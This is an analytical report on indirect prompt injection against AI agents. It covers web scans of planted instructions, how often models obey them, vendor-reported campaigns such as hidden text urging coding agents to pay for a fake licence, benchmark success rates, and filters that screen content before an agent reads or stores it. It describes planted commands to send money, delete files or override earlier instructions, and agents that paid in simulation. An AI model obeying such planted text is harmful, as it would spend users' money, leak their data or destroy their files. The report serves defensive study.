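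The Qwen models may therefore account for much of the Safe Source Paradox. Half of the eight models in the study by Nawal and colleagues belong to the Qwen2.5 family. In their main results, opposing pages raised the Qwen models' scores by about 0.70 points on average and the other four models' scores by about 0.20. The effect is probably real, but it seems to depend heavily on the model, so an average over all eight is of little use for predicting how a particular agent will behave.

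Indira Saravanan and Fraser also found that random articles produced the safest answers, partly because the models responded that the documents didn't contain the information. A model that declines only because its documents are about botanical gardens may answer once it has relevant ones, so this isn't quite the same as a refusal. The results are also limited because each test was run once and the three automated judges agreed only moderately.

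Browser agents show a much larger gap, but the cause is less clear. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compared chat models with agents that could click and type on websites. GPT-4o attempted 12% of 100 harmful tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent, with no jailbreak in either case. Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a similar difference in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* Their web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, while the model on its own refused all of them, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025).

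Reading pages may have little to do with the gap that Kumar and colleagues found. They reworded the chat requests for the browser. For example, a request to write a scam email became a request to write one and send it to a named address. Many tasks took place on a mock email or social media site, where the agent had more to type than to read. The wording, the tools and the surrounding instructions changed together, and the score counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. The result is good evidence that a chat test can't establish an agent's safety, but it doesn't provide a baseline for planted text.

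### What a study of planted prompts should control for

The best control for a document with planted text is the same document with that text removed, because everything else stays unchanged. Nawal and colleagues couldn't make this kind of comparison for a page's stance, because a page of warnings and a page of instructions are necessarily different pages.

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are harmful after it reads a planted page. That figure is invented, but the other rates here are averages from Nawal and colleagues. The planted text seems to add 31.3 percentage points when the baseline is the 28.7% rate with no page, but only 12.9 when the baseline is the 47.1% rate with ordinary relevant pages. More than half of the apparent effect would have come from reading about the subject.

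An irrelevant page would be a poor control because it leaves the refusal rate close to its no-page level or even raises it. A stricter test would add a version of the page that replaces the planted text with a harmless passage of the same length and on the same subject. If that passage weakened refusals as much as the planted text did, the planter's instructions would have had no effect beyond making the page more relevant.

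The model should also receive every version through the same tool, with the same instructions about using the page and the same order of page and request. Otherwise, a difference due to commitment or text order could look like an effect of the planted text. Researchers should report results for each model separately and count refusals on safety grounds separately from answers that decline for lack of information.

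These controls matter much less for task hijacking, because an ordinary page about opening hours gives an agent no reason to upload a file of secrets. The rate without planted text should therefore be close to zero, and nearly all of the measured attack success rate can be attributed to the planted command.

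## How common are planted prompts, and how often do current agents follow them?

In the experiments described so far, researchers supplied the planted text themselves, so their success rates don't measure how often an ordinary agent encounters such text or how much damage it has done. The damage depends on how much planted text exists, how often agents follow it, and what those agents can access, such as bank accounts. There is decent evidence about the first two, but very little about actual losses.

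### Counting planted text on the public web

The most detailed count, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, covers 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website or server). The pages made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers collected phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and expanded them into a list of 3,963 variants. A program searched every page for them, and two reviewers then checked the matches and grouped similar ones together.

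Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems. The rest were false alarms, such as tutorials, code samples and news stories about prompt injection. The real instructions appeared on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000. If a company's agents opened 20,000 random pages a day, they would come across one about every six days. Agents don't choose pages at random, though, and planted text was rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, which search tools probably favour, and more common on obscure ones.

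Far fewer people planted these texts than there were pages containing them. Site owners had added about 81% of the texts to their own sites, and another 18% were in job advertisements and other material that outsiders had posted on a platform. Only 220 texts, or 1.8%, came from visitors' comments and similar contributions.

The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. This brought the total to 15,387 texts on 2,042 hosts. Because they searched directly for the suspicious phrases, the extra 3,312 texts don't help to estimate how common planted text is, but they do broaden the picture of what it is for:

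| Apparent aim | Texts | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

A text can have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total. The researchers class disruption as offensive and the protection of personal or copyrighted material as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have had text of both types (1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042). Much of the disruption therefore seems to come from site owners who want to spoil the data that AI companies collect from them. The most common text, with 3,504 copies, was an instruction for the model to return random numbers.

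Seriously dangerous instructions were rare, making up about 1% of the collection. They included the 13 attempts at data theft and 157 texts with commands to do things like delete files or database tables. Refusal override was rarer still. Only 32 texts, on eight pages, aimed mainly to remove a model's restrictions, which makes sense because a planter usually gains nothing when a stranger's agent answers a harmful question. However, 43% of the texts borrowed the language of jailbreaks to reinforce some other instruction.

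The researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained planted text. Planted text in the ordinary elements of a page seems to disappear sooner. When the researchers visited those pages in January 2026, about a third of it was gone, in some cases because a job listing had expired.

### Is malicious text becoming more common?

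Google also searched Common Crawl, which adds 2 to 3 billion pages each month, and published its findings in April 2026. It first searched for familiar phrases, then used its Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and finally had people review the results. It found pranks, such as an instruction to change the AI's tone, and harmless guidance about what a summary should mention. Other texts promoted a business or were meant to keep AI agents away, including one that sent agents to a page that never finishes loading.

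Google found only a small number of texts aimed at stealing data, and the example it shows was a site owner's experiment. Some other texts were meant to delete the files of anyone whose assistant read the page, but Google thought the version it examined was unlikely to work. It concludes that the people who wrote the texts were mostly individuals running experiments or pranks, but it doesn't say what share of the texts fell into each category. In the other study's collection, about 10% of the texts were self-promotion. That study had no category for pranks, but about 2,500 of its texts asked for a story or an editorial on some subject, and many of those may have been jokes or traps for bots.

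Google's most quoted figure is a 32% relative increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase is hard to interpret. A rise from 25 texts to 33 would also be 32%, and one new site that repeats a text on every page could cause it. With only two measurements, we also can't distinguish a trend from ordinary variation. The figure is a reason to repeat the scan, but it doesn't show that many more agents are at risk.

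Both scans probably undercount planted prompts. They leave out most social media and anything that requires a login, and a search for known phrases will miss a planted instruction that is politely worded, in another language or inside an image. A site can also show the planted text only to AI agents and send an ordinary page to Common Crawl's collector. More importantly, neither scan covers emails, shared documents or company databases, where someone can aim a planted prompt at one particular agent, so we can infer almost nothing about the rate in an inbox from a low rate on public web pages.

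### How models respond to text from real pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* also tested whether models follow the texts it found. The researchers picked 100 different texts and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML, the server's complete response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. A person checked all 5,200 answers.

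The models followed the planted text in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small open models did so 4.2% of the time, and the two commercial models 0.6%. Models followed it most often in plain text, at 3.9% across all models and 8.0% for the small ones, compared with 1.1% for HTML. The researchers suggest that HTML preserves signs that the text was hidden, and that plain text, which many applications use, loses them.

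Failed responses explain a small part of the difference. HTML pages are long, and models failed to produce a usable answer for 20.3% of them. Excluding those failures raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4% (1.1 / 0.797).

The commercial models pointed out the planted text in about a quarter of their runs. In six runs across the whole test, a model identified the text as an injection but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

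The true rate could be somewhat higher than 1.6%. About half of the texts in the full collection were in HTTP headers, the technical notes that a server sends along with a page. These would normally appear only in the server's complete response, so some of the other runs may not have contained the planted text. However, the models had no tools, and following the text usually meant writing something silly.

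If eight in a million random pages contain planted text and models follow 1.6% of it, an agent would follow a planted instruction roughly once in every eight million pages it reads. This is a reasonable estimate for accidental encounters with crude text, but it ignores deliberate targeting, so it doesn't apply well to an agent that somebody wants to attack.

### Suspected attacks on live websites

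Two security companies have looked for targeted attacks. Both sell products meant to stop these attacks, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, and both mention those products at the end of their posts.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten texts that Forcepoint researchers found on live sites in 2026. Three are worrying if their writers meant them seriously: one tells an agent with payment tools to send $5,000 through PayPal, one contains a command to delete what may be a backup folder, and one steers agents towards a donation link.

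Several others look much less like crime. One site owner tells AI systems that copyright forbids them to answer questions about the page and that they should write a poem about corn. Another tells them to credit the owner by name and then repeat the word "cows" over and over. A third text, meant to make a model refuse to respond, has a label that includes the words "AI funnies". Even the apparent attempt to steal a secret key includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the players' term for the hidden answer in a hacking contest.

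Sewani treats all ten as attacks and suggests that similar wording on different sites points to organized tooling. The similar wording could equally come from people copying a joke they have seen elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares findings from Forcepoint and Google and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

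The two campaigns in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* are more convincing because they took real work. In one, an attacker built a site with fake documentation for a Python library and filled it with keywords so that it would rank well in searches. The attacker used hidden text on the page to tell coding agents that an error will go away once they buy a $3 developer licence. The attacker also has ten GitHub repositories that link to similar sites. Human visitors see payment options too, so the attacker doesn't depend on agents alone.

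Zscaler built an agent with a web browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on 26 language models with no real money involved. Four paid: two older Llama models from Meta, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent with no spending limit is close to a worst case, as Zscaler intended. Zscaler's post reports one result per model, so a model that didn't pay in this test might still pay occasionally.

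The other campaign used a copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a similar address. The attacker hid text in the copy instructing AI systems to treat it as the official site and rank it first. Zscaler asked the same number of models which addresses they would trust. None accepted the copy when the pages provided included the genuine site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared with other pages but not the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page. Search results that include the genuine site may therefore provide some protection, which is presumably why the attacker wanted the copy to rank first.

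### Confirmed losses

None of these reports identifies anyone who lost money or data because an agent obeyed planted text. Zscaler found that the cryptocurrency address on the fake documentation site had received payments, but the amounts were larger than the site asked for, and the company thinks the attacker may have used the address in earlier attacks. The payments Zscaler observed from agents were all simulated, although it describes its results as "demonstrating measurable real-world impact".

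Claims like this can become exaggerated as others repeat them. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns resulted in financial losses. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated, and Zscaler's post doesn't support the claim about losses. A count of incidents based on such entries would include unconfirmed harm.

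The lack of confirmed victims isn't very reassuring. A programmer whose agent spends $3 in the middle of a long task may never notice, and a company that does notice has little reason to publicize it. An investigator might struggle to trace a leaked file to a sentence on a web page that has since changed. Demonstrations, including one with self-copying text in Word documents, have also shown that real products are vulnerable.

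### Developers' tests of current models

Developers test their models with much stronger prompts than most of those the scans found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. These figures measure task hijacking, because OpenAI tests jailbreaks separately.

The training and the test both use GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, so an outsider with a different approach might do better against Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

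Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces a comparison that includes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026. The comparison uses a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks on AI systems. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

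The figures of 0.21% for Astra and 0.2% for Opus 5 come from different attacks, so they don't show that the two models are equally robust. The choice of test can change the ranking of even closely related models. In OpenAI's test, Sol was the least robust of the three versions of GPT-5.6, with an attack success rate of 3.77%, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol was the most robust of the GPT-5.6 models. Comparisons between companies therefore need the same attacks and the same number of attempts.

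An agent's tools and surroundings also affect how often attacks succeed. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through a graphical interface with extended reasoning, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. VentureBeat also reports that in coding tests of the newer Opus 4.8, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. A stronger attacker or a less restricted environment seems more likely to explain the higher coding rate than a weaker model.

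For browsing, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. This is impressive, but a test of this size cannot establish a rate of zero. If attacks worked in 2.3% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about 5% of the time (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). Attackers may also design future websites that differ from those in the sample.

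### One attempt, many attempts and adaptive attackers

Suppose an attack has a probability *p* of succeeding each time, and each attempt is independent of the others. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a model that resists 99% of attacks has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

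Real attempts are not independent, however, because some scenarios are harder than others. An attacker who has failed fifty times is probably working on a hard one. If attacks succeeded half the time in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, the average for a single attempt would still be 1%. After 100 attempts, though, the attacker would have succeeded in only about 2% of scenarios, compared with the 63% the formula gives. When attackers don't learn from their failures, the success rate over many attempts must lie between the rate for one attempt and the value the formula gives.

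The published results for Claude models all fall in that range. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which describes a Gray Swan test with what it calls very strong attacks. The last column applies the formula to the rate for one attempt:

| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
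| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% (15 attempts) | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% (15 attempts) | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% (10 attempts) | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 63.0% (100 attempts) | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | Over 99.9% |

For Opus 4.5, the attackers' success rate was almost as high after ten attempts as it would have been if the attempts were independent, but much lower than that after a hundred. Attackers seem to have succeeded fairly quickly in the vulnerable scenarios and then made slow progress in the others. This model's 63% matches the example with *p* = 0.01 only by coincidence, because its rate for one attempt was nearly five times as high.

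An adaptive attacker changes the text in response to what the model does. The formula then no longer gives an upper limit, because the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. An adaptive test is therefore usually harder for a model than a fixed list of attacks, and a model can do well on a fixed list only because the attacks are out of date.

A low success rate per attempt can also mean that an attacker who keeps trying often succeeds. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of its browser environments and reported a rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards, or 1.4% with its newest safeguards. These rates are shares of all the attacks the model encountered, so they don't show in how many environments at least one attack worked. At 1.4%, that would be about three quarters of the environments if successes were spread evenly (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.76), but it could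 be close to 1.4% of them if successes were concentrated in a few.

Unlike these attackers, someone who plants a dormant prompt usually can't watch the agent fail and then revise the page while it is still working. But many agents may read the page. If 100 do, and each independently has a 1% chance of obeying the prompt, the chance that at least one obeys is again 63%. Each user's risk is still 1%. If all the agents run the same model, they will probably tend to fail together, so the planter is more likely to get either no victims or many.

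Planters can also subscribe to the same agent, try a hundred versions of a prompt privately, and publish the one that works best. That version could be far more likely to work on the first real agent that reads it than the published rate for one attempt suggests. The results for many attempts are therefore a better guide to a careful attacker's chances, while the results for a single attempt fit the pranksters and experimenters who seem to have written most of the text that Google found. The advantage of practising weakens the longer a prompt goes unread, because the agent that eventually reads it may run a newer model than the one the planter practised on.

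## What does a filter at ingestion catch?

An ingestion-time filter checks outside content before the agent's model reads it or the agent stores it. A complete filter would first put the text into a standard form, then compare what a person would see with what the extractor produced, classify each passage, remove or mark the suspicious ones, and check again before the agent writes anything to memory. Most defences that researchers have tested do only one or two of these steps.

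Two numbers describe how well such a check works. The detection rate is the share of planted texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Both are needed, because a filter that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate.

### Putting the text into a standard form

The volunteer at the museum could have written her frog sentence with invisible characters between the letters, with Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, or in Base64. A language model might still interpret it correctly, but a program searching for the words "AI assistants" would miss it. Normalization removes the invisible characters, replaces the lookalikes and decodes the Base64, so that later steps work on ordinary text.

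Normalization takes little computation because it doesn't need a model. It detects little by itself, although invisible characters scattered through English words are suspicious. It fails on disguises that its programmers didn't expect, and it does nothing about an adversarial prompt written in plain, polite English. It can also damage harmless text, since Russian names need Cyrillic letters and Persian spelling uses an invisible character. A sensible design gives the normalized copy to the filter and keeps the original for the agent.

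### Comparing the page with the extracted text

Next, the filter can display the page as a browser would, read the words from the image, and look for extracted text that isn't there. On the museum's page, this comparison would find the white sentence. It should also find tiny text, text behind a picture, and PDFs whose hidden layer differs from the printed page.

However, displaying every page is slow. Applications extract text largely because it costs about a hundredth as much as giving page images to a model, and this check reduces that saving. Many harmless files would also fail the check. In the sample of Office files described earlier, 7% of Word documents had hidden text and 71% of presentations had speaker notes. A mismatch is therefore a better reason to examine a passage closely than to block it. The check also misses anything in plain view, such as the visible note to AI assistants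 on Saxton's fake council page.

### How AgentDojo tests a defence

Many of the results for the later steps come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built to test agents and their defences. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as getting the agent to send a security code to a stranger. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases (40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9).

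AgentDojo puts the planted text somewhere that an outsider could control and that the agent has to read, such as an incoming email, so it does not test whether the text would be retrieved. Afterward, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether money has moved or an email has gone out. AgentDojo does not use a language model for this check because text that hijacked the agent might hijack the judge too.

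Besides the attack success rate, AgentDojo reports two measures of usefulness:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task correctly, without side effects from the attack.
An agent that refused every task would have an attack success rate of zero, which is why these two measures matter.

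### Pattern rules, small classifiers and judges

Pattern rules look for known phrases. They are fast, and a person can see exactly why a rule flagged something. The scan of Common Crawl described earlier produced 15,785 false matches from 1.2 billion pages, so its false positive rate was at most about 0.0013%, much lower than that of any classifier discussed below. However, a planter can avoid detection by choosing different words.

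A small classifier learns from labeled examples instead. It scores each passage, and the filter flags those above a chosen threshold. In earlier experiments that Ahmed and colleagues review, classifiers detected known attacks better than rules did, but their performance dropped significantly on unfamiliar variations.

Published results for classifiers depend heavily on the test data. The classifier PromptSentinel-X has a reported accuracy of 98.49% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that such figures come from test data that match the training data. The criticism is reasonable, though it comes from the makers of a competing tool. The PromptSentinel-X test also had only 465 records, so a rate of 0.5% means at most two or three false alarms.

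Results on unfamiliar data can be dramatically worse. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) tested existing detectors on attacks that used pop-ups on popular websites. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, found about 2% of the attacks, and half of its alarms were false. Its predecessor found 33%, but slightly more than half of its alarms were false. (*WebAgentGuard* introduces a detector of its own, so its authors had some interest in the others doing badly.)

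Training a classifier on the attacks it misses can make it flag harmless text. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which studies planted text that waits for a trigger, trained the classifier Prompt Guard 2 on attacks placed inside several kinds of ordinary text. As it got better at finding attacks in Wikipedia text, its false positive rate there rose from 0% to 47%. The rate stayed at 3% or below on every other kind of text, so a test on emails alone would have missed the problem. The classifier may have learned to treat an encyclopedic style as a sign of an attack.

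The third option is to have a larger language model judge the text. Guard models are trained for this job. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), written by the developers of another guard model, compares several. Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, found 66% of a set of English prompt injections and typically took 86 milliseconds per item. An Nvidia model with 8 billion parameters found 85% but took 243 milliseconds.

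Llama Guard 4 also shows how detection trades off against false alarms. On one test set it missed 16% of the harmful items and flagged 24% of the harmless ones. On another it missed 69% of the harmful items and flagged 5% of the harmless ones.

A general-purpose model can also be the judge if it is prompted to look for injected instructions. A defence called PromptArmor does this and deletes whatever the judge identifies. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 26 to 28% for PromptArmor against AgentDojo's standard attacks. Kang and colleagues used smaller open models as both judge and agent, which probably explains much of the difference. Results for this kind of filter are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model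 was the judge.

### Blocking, deleting or marking

After flagging a passage, a filter can stop the agent, delete the passage, or leave it in place with a warning. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues tested a detector that stopped the agent as soon as it flagged anything. They found that it had too many false positives and made the agent significantly less useful.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, later compared several defences on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent:

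| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Small classifier | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Marking untrusted text | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The classifier stopped most attacks, but it also halved the number of tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking it. AgentDojo tasks take about 3.5 steps on average, so if false alarms are independent and any one of them ruins the task, a fairly modest false positive rate of about 18% per tool result would be enough to halve the completed tasks (0.82³·⁵ ≈ 0.50). Longer tasks would fail more often. On τ-bench, a benchmark of longer conversational tasks, the classifier reduced the share of tasks completed without an attack from 51.7% to 6.9%.

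The sanitizer is a language model that receives the user's task and a tool's output, then rewrites the output without the suspicious instructions. The agent sees only the rewritten version. If the sanitizer makes a mistake, the agent may lose one sentence, whereas a mistake by a blocking filter would end the whole task. Sanitizing requires an extra model call for every tool result. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report 2.67 times as many output tokens as for the undefended agent, but only about half as many input tokens.

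They also report that the sanitizer missed 0.47% of attacks and had no false positives, but benign utility fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. Some of this drop may be chance, since both figures have a margin of error of more than five points. The researchers found nine tasks on which the agent repeatedly did worse with the sanitizer. In seven of them, the agent had the information it needed and made a mistake anyway. In the other two, the sanitizer had removed text the agent needed, despite its false positive rate of zero.

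Marking is the least invasive approach. One version, spotlighting, puts special delimiters around all tool output and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. It needs no detector and adds few tokens, but on AgentDojo it left the attack success rate at 41.7%, and on τ-bench it made almost no difference (52.6% compared with 56.1%). These results fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models make poor use of role labels. Developers can also train a model to respect such marks, but that changes the model rather than filtering its input.

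Repeating the user's request after every tool result worked better than marking and didn't reduce benign utility. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that it would work against an attacker who knows about it, because the attacker could refer to the repetition in the planted text.

### How weak tests flatter filters

Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that when a simple sanitizer can stop every attack in a benchmark, the attacks are probably too easy, so a rate of 0.0% doesn't show that the problem is solved. Most of the attacks use a fixed template with obvious signs such as special tags.

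They therefore tried stronger attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks in three stages, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. The first stage used a standard AgentDojo attack. The second disguised the instruction as metadata that looked trustworthy, sometimes next to an obviously malicious decoy. In the third, a language model with information about the defence revised the text over ten rounds. Against the sanitizer, the cumulative success rate was zero after the first stage, 12.5% after the second and 30.0% after the third. Against PromptArmor, it was 8.0%, 72.0% and 75.5%. The sanitizer may do better because it rewrites the whole output and doesn't depend on recognizing the exact passage to delete.

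The researchers also found errors in the benchmarks. In some AgentDojo cases, the planted text overwrites information that the task requires, such as the amount on a bill, so no agent could complete them. Others failed an agent for sending one more message than expected, even if the right message was among them. Correcting such cases raised GPT-4o's utility under one attack from 60.9% to 72.2% with no defence in place.

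In another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the test program added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from over 70% to 9.25%, which is lower than the 16.3% recorded with the sanitizer on the original version. Most of what the benchmark measured was therefore not the effect of planted text.

AgentDojo also makes filters look less harmful than they are. Its outside content rarely contains instructions that the agent should follow, so a filter can delete every command and lose almost nothing. Real pages often contain useful instructions. If the museum's page tells school groups to book by email, a filter that deletes that sentence keeps the teacher from learning how to book.

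*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures this drawback. Each of its 60 tasks includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent must read to finish the task, such as a request to log in before paying. The benchmark pairs these tasks with attacks to make 560 test cases. Two small classifiers, from ProtectAI and PIGuard, mistook helpful instructions for attacks so often that the agent completed almost nothing. Prompt Guard 2 and spotlighting provided too little protection.

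A classifier that reads one passage at a time cannot always determine whether an instruction is trustworthy. Li, Wen and colleagues point out that the same instruction may be trustworthy in a site's official interface and suspicious in a customer's review. The filter would need access to where the instruction appeared on the page and what the user had asked for.

### Checking what the model intends to do

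Kang and colleagues argue that instructions on a page are harmless if the model does not follow them, so a defence should look for instructions that the model intends to follow. Their defence, IntentGuard, therefore works after the model has read the page, not before.

It inserts text at the start of the model's reasoning that leads the model to list the instructions it plans to carry out. At the end of the reasoning, it makes the model revise the list in case the page has changed the model's plan. A program then compares the words of each listed instruction with every part of the context window. If an instruction came from a tool result, the system either asks the user for confirmation or masks that part of the result and runs the model again.

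With Qwen3-32B on AgentDojo, IntentGuard reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 46.8% to 4.3%. Against an attacking model that kept revising its text, the rate fell from 72.3% to 9.2%. On Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites, the same kind of attack always worked on the undefended model and worked 8.5% of the time with IntentGuard. In tests without attacks, IntentGuard raised no false alarms, and utility fell in only one of four combinations of model and benchmark, from 84% to 81%.

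The absence of false alarms is less impressive than it seems, because Kang and colleagues treat any instruction from outside content as malicious. They acknowledge that a user may want an agent to complete the to-do items in an email, and suggest that the user mark such content as trusted. False alarms would presumably be frequent on a benchmark like AgentDyn.

The model's list is also incomplete. When the researchers checked it during attacks on AgentDojo, the model had carried out 10.9% of all the instructions without listing them. It carried out 30.2% in total, so it left out more than a third of those it acted on (0.109 / 0.302 ≈ 0.36). Some of the unlisted instructions were probably the user's own, and omitting those does no harm. But if the model leaves an attacker's instruction off the list, the attack gets past the defence entirely.

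### Combining several checks

Ahmed and colleagues combine three checks for chatbots that look up documents. The first uses pattern rules and a classifier to screen what the user types. The second gives retrieved documents lower priority than the operator's instructions, based on where the documents came from. The third examines the chatbot's answer before the user sees it. In 5,080 test samples on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, the checks together reduced the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a false positive rate of 4.8% and a typical delay of 61.2 milliseconds.

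The framework's overall rate was 11.3%, compared with 38.6% for the best single-layer defence, so combining the layers clearly helped. But the 11.3% pools attacks typed by users with attacks planted in documents, so we can't tell from it how well the framework handles planted text. The first layer inspects only what users type, so for a planted document the reduction must come from the ranking and the check on the answer.

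### Checking before the agent writes to memory

A filter gets one more chance when the agent is about to save something. In their study of sleeper attacks, Li and colleagues compared three defences on four models, with 450 delayed attacks per model:

| Defence | Average attack success rate | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 14.7–42.4% |
| Warning in the agent's prompt | 21.4% | 13.3–34.2% |
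| Guard model on tool results | 19.8% | 9.8–30.7% |
| Guard model on tool results and memory writes | 16.4% | 11.3–22.2% |

The warning instructed the agent to rely mainly on the user's current request, to treat tool results and saved notes as possibly invalid, and to save information only when the user clearly wanted it saved. Its effect varied widely by model. The rate fell from 42.4% to 18.0% for DeepSeek-R1, but only from 36.9% to 34.2% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

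In the second defence, Llama Guard 4 checked each tool result together with the user's request. If it classified the result as unsafe, the system added a warning and let the agent continue. The guard had instructions not to flag a result merely for containing account numbers, addresses or similar details. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but a corrupted fact is itself this kind of detail.

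The third defence also checked every attempt to change a memory or a skill, and blocked those that its guard judged unsafe. The guard was given the user's request and the proposed change, but not the page that the information came from, so an attacker's address saved as the user's default would look like any other address. A provenance label on the proposed memory, showing where the information came from, would give the guard a better basis for its decision.

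The drop from 19.8% to 16.4% may not be due to the check on memory writes, because the third defence also used a different guard model, AgentDoG, to read the tool results. For Qwen3.5-Flash, the defence without the memory check did slightly better (9.8% compared with 11.3%). A third of the attacks used only the conversation history, which the agent keeps without calling a tool, so the check had no writes to block in those cases. A fair test would keep the same guard model and switch only the memory check on and off. It would also count how many harmless memories the guard blocked, because an assistant is less useful if it forgets its user's real preferences.

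### When almost every page is harmless

A filter's false positive rate matters most when planted text is rare. Suppose that a company's agents read one million pages, 100 of which contain planted text, and that the filter flags 95% of those 100 pages and 1% of the rest. A filter with these rates would look good in most published comparisons.

The filter catches 95 of the 100 planted texts. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 pages, which makes 9,999 false alarms. In general, if π is the share of pages with planted text, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

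*d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1 − π)) = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

Someone who checked every alarm would look at more than a hundred harmless pages for each planted one, and would probably stop paying attention long before the end. A lower false positive rate changes this considerably, with the detection rate still at 95%:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
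| 4.8%, as in the layered framework | 47,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.5%, as reported for PromptSentinel-X | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

A filter's alarms are less reliable on the public web, where the Common Crawl scan found planted text on only about eight pages in a million. With a false positive rate of 1%, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. An inbox under deliberate attack could have a much higher share of planted text, which would make the same filter far more useful there.

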